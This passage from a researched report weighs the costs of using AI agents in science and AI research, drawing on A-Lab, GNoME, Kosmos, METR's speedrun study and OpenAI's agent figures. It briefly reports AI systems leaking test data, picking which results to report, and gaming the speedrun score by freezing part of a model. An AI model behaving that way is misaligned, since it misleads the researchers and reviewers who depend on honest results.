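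A postdoc's salary also pays for someone who runs experiments, writes grant applications and mentors students, and who usually leaves with skills that another laboratory can use. Spending on AI is easier to stop. A laboratory can spend $5,000 on agents one month and nothing the next, so it can try them on a project for which it would hesitate to hire someone.

### The cost of large teams

Scientific papers had an average of two authors before the mid-1970s and have six today, according to The Transmitter. One explanation is the "burden of knowledge". As a field accumulates results, a newcomer has to learn more before reaching its frontier. Researchers respond by specialising, so a project that spans several specialities needs several people.

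Larger teams need more coordination because every pair of members may need to agree on something, and a team of two has one pair while a team of six has 15. A weekly one-hour meeting of six people takes 288 person-hours over 48 weeks, which costs almost $29,000 at $100 an hour. That excludes time spent writing emails or waiting for a colleague's part of the analysis.

Coordination time grows with the number of pairs of people on a project, which is the basis for the view that agents will let small teams do what large ones did. The attack on HAWK, for example, took one researcher and a model. If an agent can handle the statistics and the programming, a project may need three people instead of six, which cuts the number of pairs from 15 to three. If each pair needs 40 hours of coordination over a project, the total falls from 600 hours to 120. The three people could each spend up to 160 more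 hours supervising agents before using up that saving.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, cites a developers' claim that Kosmos, a research system from the AI organisation FutureHouse, does six months of research in a day. The figure relies on early users' estimates. If it were right, Kosmos would produce ten years' worth of work in 20 days. Checking that work would still take someone six months, even if they needed only 5% of the time a researcher would have taken to do it.

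Data on published papers show only small changes in research teams so far. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, which asks authors to state who did what. The average team shrank from 6.62 authors in 2018–2019 to 6.23 in 2024–2025. The share of a team that helped develop the ideas was 2.6 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, after adjusting for team size, field and other characteristics. For teams of ten, that is about one fewer person developing ideas for every four papers. The share that took part in writing fell by a similar amount, and each researcher took on a slightly narrower range of tasks.

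These changes came mainly from new combinations of authors. Teams in which exactly the same people had published together before barely changed how they divided the work, and their average size rose from 4.19 to 4.85. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that established habits make a team harder to reorganise. They compared papers from before and after ChatGPT's launch, so they cannot show that AI caused the differences.

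Larger effects may come later. The two economists point out that factories at first fitted electric power into their existing layouts, and that the full gains came only after owners redesigned the buildings and the work. But it would be risky to plan a project now with half the usual team unless its members have already worked that way.

Which specialists a team can do without depends on the field. Bianchini and Coroama draw on a distinction between tasks that AI opens to more people and tasks that it concentrates among experts. More people may be able to do data analysis in the social sciences, because it no longer requires much technical training. In theoretical physics, AI can explore possible solutions, but using them well takes deep expertise. A team that replaces its statistician with an agent loses the person best able to notice a statistical error, so it may need to pay a statistician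 for a few hours' work on each paper.

### Training people who can check the work

Routine work is also how junior researchers learn. A student who cleans data for months learns to recognise a faulty instrument or an impossible value. If agents take over that work, the laboratory saves money now but may later have fewer people who can tell when an agent is wrong. Agents might also shorten training by explaining unfamiliar methods on demand, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

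An estimator can treat training as a fixed cost. Suppose a laboratory spends $8,000 to have a student do 200 hours of analysis by hand that an agent could have done. If the student can then take over three hours of checking a week from the professor in the earlier example, the laboratory saves $110 an hour, or almost $16,000 a year, and recovers the cost of the training in about six months. A laboratory running a one-year project with no plans to continue it has much less reason to pay for training, which is a problem for science as a whole if most funding comes in short grants.

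### Money and permission

Winning a grant takes many hours of writing because most applications fail. If an application takes 120 hours and one in five succeeds, each grant takes 600 hours of writing. An AI system that halves the writing time cuts this to 300 hours, provided that other applicants don't have one. If everyone uses the time saved to submit twice as many applications for the same amount of money, the success rate falls to one in ten, each grant takes 600 hours again, and reviewers have twice as much to read.

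Approvals usually take few working hours but a lot of elapsed time. Suppose a team waits nine months for a funding decision and two months for an ethics committee, and then works for a year. If agents make the work twice as fast, the project takes 17 months instead of 23, a reduction of only 26%. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

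Waiting also costs money if people have nothing else to do. Four researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and lose half their time during a two-month wait cost the project about $33,000. A team can avoid much of this by applying for ethics approval while it waits for the funding decision. In this example, that shortens the schedule by two months, though some paperwork may be wasted. The team can also ask the committee to approve a range of doses or materials at the start, so that an agent's new proposals don't each need separate approval.

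## Paying for the interpretation of ambiguous results

The earlier screening calculation assumed that every laboratory test gives the right answer. Real test results are often ambiguous, and resolving them can cost more than the original experiment.

Suppose a laboratory finds that batteries with a new coating last 5% longer than batteries without it. The difference may be noise, because individual batteries vary. Testing more batteries would reduce the margin of error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number tested. If the first test used 20 batteries at $200 each, halving the margin would take 80 in total and raise the cost from $4,000 to $16,000.

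Testing more batteries won't help if a faulty charger caused the difference, or if the coated batteries happened to contain fresher electrolyte. To rule these out, the team has to swap chargers or make new batteries from a single batch. The coating may also work in a one-month test at room temperature but not over ten years in a car. In that case the team has measured the wrong thing and needs a longer, more expensive test.

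A test of an AI model can also measure the wrong thing. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, describe a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets but predicted forces that did not match Newton's. A researcher who scored only the paths might have concluded that the model had learned how gravity works.

### False discoveries and the price of replication

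Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. With this threshold, a project that tests many hypotheses can produce many false positives. Suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. On average, 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones (5% of 900) will pass, so more than a third of the 125 apparent discoveries will be wrong.

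The table shows how the result depends on the base rate, and what happens if the team repeats every positive test once.

| True hypotheses per 1,000 | True and false positives | Share false | True and false after one repeat | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 and 45 | 36% | 64 and 2 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 and 50 | 86% | 6 and 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.8 and 50 | 98% | 0.6 and 2 | 80% |

If each test costs $1,000, the first round costs $1 million. In the first row, repeating the 125 positive tests adds $125,000. The repeats miss 16 of the 80 true effects, so each confirmed discovery costs about $17,600, compared with $12,500 per true positive before the repeats. The team could instead make the first test a thousand times stricter, but each test would need about three times as many measurements to detect the same effects, which would raise the total cost to about $3 million.

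Replication by an independent laboratory costs far more than repeating a test in the original laboratory. The cancer-biology project described at the start spent an average of about $53,000 per paper, and at that rate replicating 125 findings would cost $6.6 million.

*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (Song, Law and Cheng, 2026) deals with this problem on a larger scale. Its agents evaluated two million candidate rules for telling plausible crystals from implausible ones. If all the rules had been worthless and each had been tested once at the 5% level, about 100,000 would have passed. The agents therefore set each rule's threshold on one group of known crystals, tested it on another group and then looked for counterexamples.

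Eight rules survived the attempts to refute them, which also overturned eleven conclusions that had looked promising. Some rules had detected only how the researchers damaged crystals for the test. The second group of crystals cost little because it was already in databases, whereas a laboratory would have had to pay for new measurements.

### The A-Lab dispute

Replication protects against chance, but a laboratory that misreads its measurements will probably misread the repeats too. The A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley described earlier, is a well-documented example. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days. The A-Lab worked in five steps.

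1. Researchers chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so, and that a database listed as theoretical.
2. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures.
3. Robots mixed, heated and ground the powders, then measured how they scattered X-rays.
4. Software worked out which crystals the sample contained and in what proportions.
5. If the target made up no more than half of the sample, an algorithm proposed another recipe.

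The dispute concerns the fourth step. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms, producing a pattern of peaks. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. But different crystals, or mixtures of them, can produce almost the same pattern.

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to re-examine the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as successes, not counting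 seven partial successes:

- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern was a very poor fit, often missing strong peaks.
- In eight, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 24, nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known.
- In three, the identification was right but the compound was not new.

In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share the same positions at random. The A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄, for example, should have had magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would have produced an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees. The sample lacked that peak. The size of its repeating unit was about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel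 atom. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and did not present their own fits as definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted more data to support the results. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

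Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, they report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They write that they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

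The correction resolves some of the dispute, because a laboratory can make the compound it aimed for even if somebody else made it first. The two groups still disagree about the quality of some fits. Anyone estimating the cost per success has to decide whether to count every target compound made or only new materials. If the campaign had cost $1 million, each compound would have cost about $24,000 on the original count and $28,000 on the corrected one. On the critics' count, the campaign produced no new materials.

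The team could have afforded careful human interpretation if it had limited it to the apparent successes. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. If an expert needed four hours for each pattern, keeping up would have taken ten or eleven people working eight-hour days. Checking only the 41 reported successes would have taken one person about four weeks and cost about $16,000 at $100 an hour.

Several of the same researchers have since built Dara, a program that reports every combination of known crystals that fits a pattern well. In *Dara*, Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) tested it on 20 patterns from A-Lab reactions. Dara's top answer accounted for all the peaks in 15 patterns, and a widely used commercial program's did so in seven. A human expert, who had access to Dara's suggestions, accounted for all the peaks in 16. An interpretation that accounts for every peak can still be wrong.

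A second test used mixtures whose ingredients the researchers already knew. Dara identified 18 of 20 mixtures correctly from two-minute scans and all 20 from eight-minute scans. The extra six minutes per scan cost much less than resolving such errors in published papers.

Some ambiguities need a different kind of measurement. Recatala Gomez (2026) describes an A-Lab that combines X-ray diffraction with a technique that identifies the elements in a sample. Leeman and colleagues warn that such methods usually give an average for the whole sample, which can mislead if the sample is a mixture.

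### How many of GNoME's crystals were new?

Critics raised similar objections to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for predicting crystals. In 2023 its developers reported 2.2 million new structures, including about 380,000 that they considered stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" that any of the stable structures were all of new, credible and useful.

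They chose ten of these structures at random and matched every one to a known type. That result is compatible with a true share of matches as low as about 74%. An entry that matches a known type also isn't necessarily a duplicate, because its composition can be new. The 11% of entries that contain highly radioactive elements, such as actinium or plutonium, more clearly have few practical uses.

Many other entries put nearly identical elements in separate positions. GNoME used simulations at absolute zero, which favour such ordering, but the elements would probably mix at the temperatures where chemists make most of these materials.

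Song and colleagues measured the effect in 5,000 GNoME structures. About 41% broke their rule on how many distinct positions a crystal should have, compared with 8% of the real crystals they used to set the rule. They examined 150 of the failures and found that 113 contained elements similar enough to treat as one. Treating them as one brought 78% of those 113 within the rule. Artificial ordering therefore seems to explain nearly 60% of the failures, or almost a quarter of the database. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) cites predictions that most GNoME structures are prone to disorder.

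Whether chemists can make the crystals matters more to a buyer than how many there are. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used two scores to assess this for 554,054 GNoME structures, and 92,310 passed both. If the original search had cost $10 million, each prediction would have cost $18, and each one that passed both scores would have cost $108, excluding the cost of making any crystals. The same paper found that chemists had recently made seventeen of the structures.

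Later systems have had the same problem. The developers of MatterGen, which generates crystal structures, tried to account for disorder when they validated it. But according to a reanalysis cited in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), their validation compound belonged to a known family of disordered compounds.

### How accurate is Kosmos?

Kosmos is an AI system that analyses existing datasets, and its interpretations have been scored separately from its other work. In a run of up to 12 hours, its agents read about 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* gives a launch price of $200 per run, which the company called heavily discounted.

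For *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
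| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Nineteen interpretations are a small sample, compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 80%, and Kosmos's developers chose the reports. If the measured accuracies hold and errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on one statement of each type has about a 41% chance that all three are accurate.

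In one run, Kosmos analysed molecules from the brains of cooled mice and concluded that cells were recycling certain molecules rather than making more of them from scratch. The dataset recorded how much of each molecule was present but not how fast cells produced it, so, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, it could not rule out new production. A researcher who wanted to settle the question would have to pay for another experiment.

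Checking a report costs much more than producing one. The three reports averaged 34 statements each, of which about seven would be wrong. If each statement takes half an hour to check, a report takes 17 hours, which costs $1,700 at $100 an hour, more than eight times the price of the run. Even accurate statements may be of little use. Edison Scientific says that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

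### Proofs that people do not yet understand

In mathematics, a computer can establish that a result is right without anybody understanding why. A proof checked in Lean may still be too long or strange for mathematicians to learn much from. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's 722 manuscripts as a case where reviewing, correcting and absorbing results has become the bottleneck.

According to Google DeepMind, some mathematicians already complain that AI-generated proofs are long and hard to follow, although other proofs are short and elegant. Thang Luong, who led the company's work on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and choose the next questions. Both men have a professional interest in this future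 because they build such systems, but their concern about understanding the proofs goes against that interest.

How much to spend on understanding a result depends on how people will use it. An engineer who wants a faster way to multiply matrices only needs to know that the method works, but a mathematician who hopes to extend it, as the FunSearch researchers extended theirs, needs to know why it works.

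Project budgets rarely include the cost of understanding the results, because it falls on readers. If 25 specialists each spend 40 hours reading a proof, their time is worth $100,000 at $100 an hour, roughly ten times the cost of solving an open Erdős problem. A clear explanation that halves the reading time would save $50,000, so paying an AI model or a mathematician to write one could be a better use of money than searching for another proof.

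### Can AI take over interpretation?

AI can take over some interpretation when its error rates are known and people have the resources to deal with the errors. Song and colleagues' eight rules automatically review crystal structures. On crystals that the agents had not used to develop the rules, the full set caught 91% of deliberately damaged structures but rejected 18% of real ones. The loosest set rejected only 0.8% of real structures but caught only 29% of damaged ones.

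Suppose a database receives 10,000 structures, 100 of them faulty, and an expert spends half an hour on each one that the reviewer flags.

| Set of rules | Faulty structures caught | Sound structures flagged | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91 | 1,802 | 947 hours |
| Loosest | 29 | 79 | 54 hours |

Running the full set on 10,000 small structures takes about ten minutes of computing time, so nearly all the cost is in following up its warnings. Experts spend an average of ten hours on these for each fault they find, compared with two hours for the loosest set. The extra time is worth paying for only if a missed fault is expensive.

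If a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and each takes 18 hours of reviewers' time, the total is 18,000 hours. If AI doubles the number of submissions, an automated reviewer has to halve the human time per paper to keep the total at 18,000 hours.

An automated reviewer can also miss problems that the finished paper doesn't show. Channing and Ghosh cite work by Luo and colleagues, who found that AI research systems sometimes let test data leak into training or chose which results to report after seeing them. An agent that analyses pure noise in 20 independent ways has a 64% chance of finding at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. If the paper reports only one such result, a reviewer needs the record of the other 19 analyses to see the problem.

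DeBardeleben argues that a reviewer should be able to trace each conclusion back to the measurements and repeat the analysis, because a series of true statements can still lead to an unsupported claim. Kosmos already links every statement to code or a paper. The links make mistakes easier to find, but about two in five of its interpretations were still wrong.

Repeating a run improves data analysis more than interpretation. Suppose a buyer pays for three independent runs and accepts the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. At Kosmos's accuracy rates, the majority would be right 94% of the time on data analysis, up from 86% for a single run, but only 62% of the time on interpretation, up from 58%. The real gains would probably be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

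A check that uses a different method can find errors that another vote would miss. One of Song and colleagues' agents concluded that the chemist Linus Pauling's rules for crystals pointed the wrong way when used to compare structures with the same composition, and proposed a mechanism. Further checks showed that the agent had counted ties as failures, which invalidated both the conclusion and the proposed mechanism. A buyer who can afford three runs may do better to pay for one analysis and spend the rest on trying to refute it.

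## A worked case: the costs of AI research itself

Most experiments in AI research consist of changing a program that trains a model, running it and measuring how well the model performs. Agents can do all of this, since it requires no cells, crystals or patients. But AI research may not become cheap as quickly as parts of mathematics have, because training a large model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and agents can increase the cost further by proposing more experiments. An estimate therefore needs to include inference cost, experiment compute (the computing power used to run experiments) and salaries.

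### What a 1% speedup costs people

The best-documented small example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants all use eight Nvidia H100 processors, and their models must reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text they have not seen, but almost everything else can be changed. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

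METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argued in April that such contests provide good evidence about AI research, because their long history shows roughly how much effort progress takes and agents can compete under comparable conditions (METR, 2026). In July, METR used the speedrun to compare people and agents on cost.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six took about 142 hours and produced a total speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. These estimates were too low for the six known cases, so METR corrected them. The corrected estimates came to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

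The estimate is probably too low. It leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over 18 records, that adds almost 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out the work behind published papers that contributors borrowed from. It leaves out computing too, but this makes little difference. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

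### The expenditure horizon

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The measure assumes that agents find easy improvements quickly and then slow down more than people do, because they can find only certain kinds of improvement. An agent that kept up with people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

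A team should usually stop the agent well before the horizon. Suppose an agent gains 0.8% for its first $500 and another 0.5% for the next $2,750. People would also charge $3,250 for the full 1.3%, so that is the horizon, and a team that spends that much on the agent saves nothing. If the team stops the agent at $500, it saves $1,500, because people would have charged $2,000 for the same 0.8%. People can then provide the next 0.5% for $1,250, less than half of the agent's $2,750.

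METR ran agents based on six models, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each run had 32 H100s available throughout, and could cost up to $10,000 and last up to five days. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents used the H100s inefficiently, but expects that a cheaper set-up would not greatly change the horizons or the largest speedups.

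The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The table shows the two best models, with horizons under three assumptions about what people cost.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-testing | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of that speedup the maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |
| Horizon if people cost $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people cost $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
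| Horizon if people cost $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but their gains were chance variation and vanished when METR retested the final programs. METR checked each claimed improvement by running it more than 40 times. One training run uses eight processors for about 86 seconds, which costs about 40 cents at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. Repeating the run 40 times to guard against a false positive therefore costs only about $16.

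Some of the gains that survived were of little use to the project. The speedrun's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but those ideas accounted for a smaller share of the speedup. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He would reject its trick of freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, which METR considers a form of gaming the score. Many of the other changes only adjusted settings, and he thought these would be less useful for other models.

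Together, the three entries show where the money goes. Suppose the Opus 4.8 run cost the full $10,000, experiments made up 80% of that, and a researcher spent ten hours on set-up and checking. We compare this with people making the same 1.5% speedup at METR's rate.

| Entry | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $2,000 | Not counted |
| Experiment compute | $8,000 | About $300 |
| Salaries | $1,500 | $3,750 |
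| Total | $11,500 | About $4,050 |

Free inference would cut the agent's total cost by 17%, while halving the experiments would cut it by 35%. If we count only the speedup that the maintainer would accept, the agent costs about $12,800 per 1% of speedup, nearly five times as much as people.

The comparison depends heavily on the human rate. If people cost $10,000 per 1%, the whole $10,000 run would have been better value than hiring them. Counting the hours of background thinking might double METR's rate, but that rate would have to quadruple to reach $10,000.

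Horizons may be higher elsewhere, partly because the starting program already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer for the agents to find. METR also tested agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do better than either alone. On the other hand, the developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the newest models could change the results, and both companies have released stronger ones since the study.

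### Why a cheap experiment may not predict a costly one

An AI company wants to know whether a change will help its next large model, which is far more expensive to train than one that takes 86 seconds. Training cost is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it learns from, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, costs about 100 times as much to train. The table applies that rule to the 40-cent NanoGPT run.

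| Size of model and training text | One run | Forty repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Same as NanoGPT | $0.40 | $16 |
| 10 times larger | $40 | $1,600 |
| 100 times larger | $4,000 | $160,000 |
| 1,000 times larger | $400,000 | $16 million |

Forty repeats are easy to run for the smallest model but not for the largest. Larger runs may need fewer repeats if their results vary less, but even a single large run takes a lot of compute.

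Small experiments can mislead for several reasons. A change that speeds up early learning may matter a great deal in an 86-second run but hardly at all in a three-month run. The best settings often depend on model size. Large models also train on thousands of processors at once, so a change that reduces arithmetic can still slow training if the processors have to exchange more data. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars before they can measure how a new training method performs on a leading model.

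Some results from small experiments do carry over to larger models. Muon, a method of adjusting a model during training, came from the NanoGPT speedrun and is now widely used. METR also expects some improvements, such as those that reduce the cost of running a trained model, to be cheap to check even for leading models.

Companies can limit the cost by testing ideas at increasing scales. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas at $20 each, the best ten at $4,000 each and the best three at $400,000 each. The total is about $1.24 million, and the last three tests account for 97% of it. An agent that made the first two stages free would save 3%. An agent that correctly predicted that one of the last three ideas would fail could save $400,000, or 32%. The last stage can still be worth paying for, because a 1% saving on a $100 million training run is $1 million.

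### How AI companies divide their computing

Experiments probably use more computing than the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion went to research and development and about $2 billion to running models for users. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other work that led up to those models. The estimate covers only one company, and the proportions may have changed since.

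An estimate based on the cost of the final training run would therefore miss most of the cost of the research. If a company spends $400 million on the final run, and that run is a quarter of its research computing, the total computing cost is $1.6 billion. The other $1.2 billion includes the cost of ideas that failed, much as the cost of an approved drug includes the cost of drugs that did not reach the market.

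Processors that a company already owns still have a cost, since using them for one experiment usually means delaying another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives an example. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models because of evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Within a week, the processors assigned to Astra in one group of training experiments fell by 59%, but larger allocations to other models offset about 85% of that drop. An estimator should therefore price a company's own processors at what they could earn in their next best use.

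### What OpenAI spends on agents

OpenAI has published two sets of measurements of its own research staff, a group that also includes managers and people who build infrastructure. The October figures in the table come from its November report, as described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent workday is eight hours of one agent running, and the dollar figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers.

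| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, which corresponds to a $300,000 salary, a researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. By this rough comparison, the median researcher's agents cost half as much as the researcher in August and twice as much in October. At the 90th percentile, agents cost about 19 times as much as the researcher. These ratios are probably too high, because OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models and many of its researchers earn more than $300,000.

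Spending is growing too fast to extrapolate very far. The fourfold rise in the table matches the pace Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to almost $10 million per researcher per day.

Between August and October, median spending quadrupled, but the average running time of agents rose only 1.8-fold. An hour of agent work may therefore have become about twice as expensive, although comparing a median with an average is risky. EconoTimes lists a shift to more expensive models among OpenAI's possible explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a related concern about agents in general. If the length of the tasks agents can do and the cost of doing them both triple each year, their cost relative to people stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the task length, agents become less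 competitive even as they become more capable.

The price is easier to judge alongside how often agents succeed. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

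Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. Specifying it for an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand.

| Success rate | Average time saved | Most the agent can cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two- to four-hour tasks, March) | 11 minutes | $28 |
| 46% (the same tasks, October) | 53 minutes | $132 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1 hour 52 minutes | $280 |
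| 25% (code for running models) | 15 minutes | $38 |

Doubling the success rate multiplied the time saved by almost five, because the half-hour spent specifying and checking stayed the same. A laboratory that applies OpenAI's average success rate to its own work could easily overestimate or underestimate the time saved severalfold.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff, and The Rundown AI says the staff would be traded for three months of access. On a team of ten people who each earn $300,000 a year, four people cost $300,000 over three months. Agents for all ten would cost about $1.4 million over 60 working days at the October median. By this measure, the agents are worth their list price only if each person costs the company about $1.4 million a year. The question was hypothetical,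 so the answers are weak evidence of what the agents are worth.

A full estimate for one researcher has to include experiments. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on experiment compute and has 1,000 researchers, each using $2,400 of agents a day for 240 working days a year.

| Entry | Cost per researcher per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $576,000 | 15% |
| Experiment compute | $3 million | 77% |
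| Salary | $300,000 | 8% |

On these assumptions, agents that chose experiments well enough to save a fifth of the computing would pay for themselves, even if they saved no working time. Agents that only ran more experiments of the same quality would increase the total cost.

### Whether AI research has become faster

None of OpenAI's figures measures research progress. Spending rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they get no more done. Running time includes hours when an agent is stuck or pursuing a bad idea. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading that ratio as research going three times as fast. The success rates come closer to measuring progress, but researchers may have learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well. A completed task can also belong to a project that produces nothing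 useful.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing capacity grew too, so agents may not be the cause. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures, because the tasks that agents do badly, and perhaps computing, will limit it. How much limited computing slows progress depends on how far extra labour can replace computing, which economists have found hard to estimate.

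A better measure would start from the models that the research produces. METR took this approach at Anthropic, and The Rundown AI gives the main results. On clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, so improvement that used to take a year would take a little over six months. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. However, it had no comparison group, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version. Progress may also be faster on clearly defined tasks than on the vaguer problems that make up much of research.

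Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

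The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it for a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

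The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Agents that speed up debugging and tuning can help a company release several versions of a model in quick succession without making the best version improve any faster. AI could also be contributing a lot even if the rate of improvement is steady, because new ideas may be getting harder to find and progress might otherwise have slowed. The report came out as the run of releases began, so some of the change may have happened later. But an interview about successful products is weaker evidence than an index tracked over time, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much faster the research has become.

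## Turning costs into a forecast of pace

A forecast of how much faster research becomes has to combine the speed-ups at every stage, because a huge speed-up in one stage may barely speed up the whole process. There are several ways to combine them, and they can give answers that differ by a factor of ten or more from the same inputs.

### Adding up the time

The simplest method is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how much a program could gain from extra processors. If a share p of the original time becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same,

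**speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / k]**

Suppose a laboratory project takes 100 weeks. Reading, planning, analysis and writing take 40 weeks. Experiments take 45, in 15 rounds of three weeks each, and the team spends 15 weeks waiting for approvals and deliveries. If AI makes the 40 weeks of desk work instant, the project takes 60 weeks and runs 1.67 times as fast.

Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. Doubling the speed of desk work saves 20 of the possible 40 weeks, and making it ten times faster saves 36. Going from ten times to a thousand times faster saves less than four more weeks.

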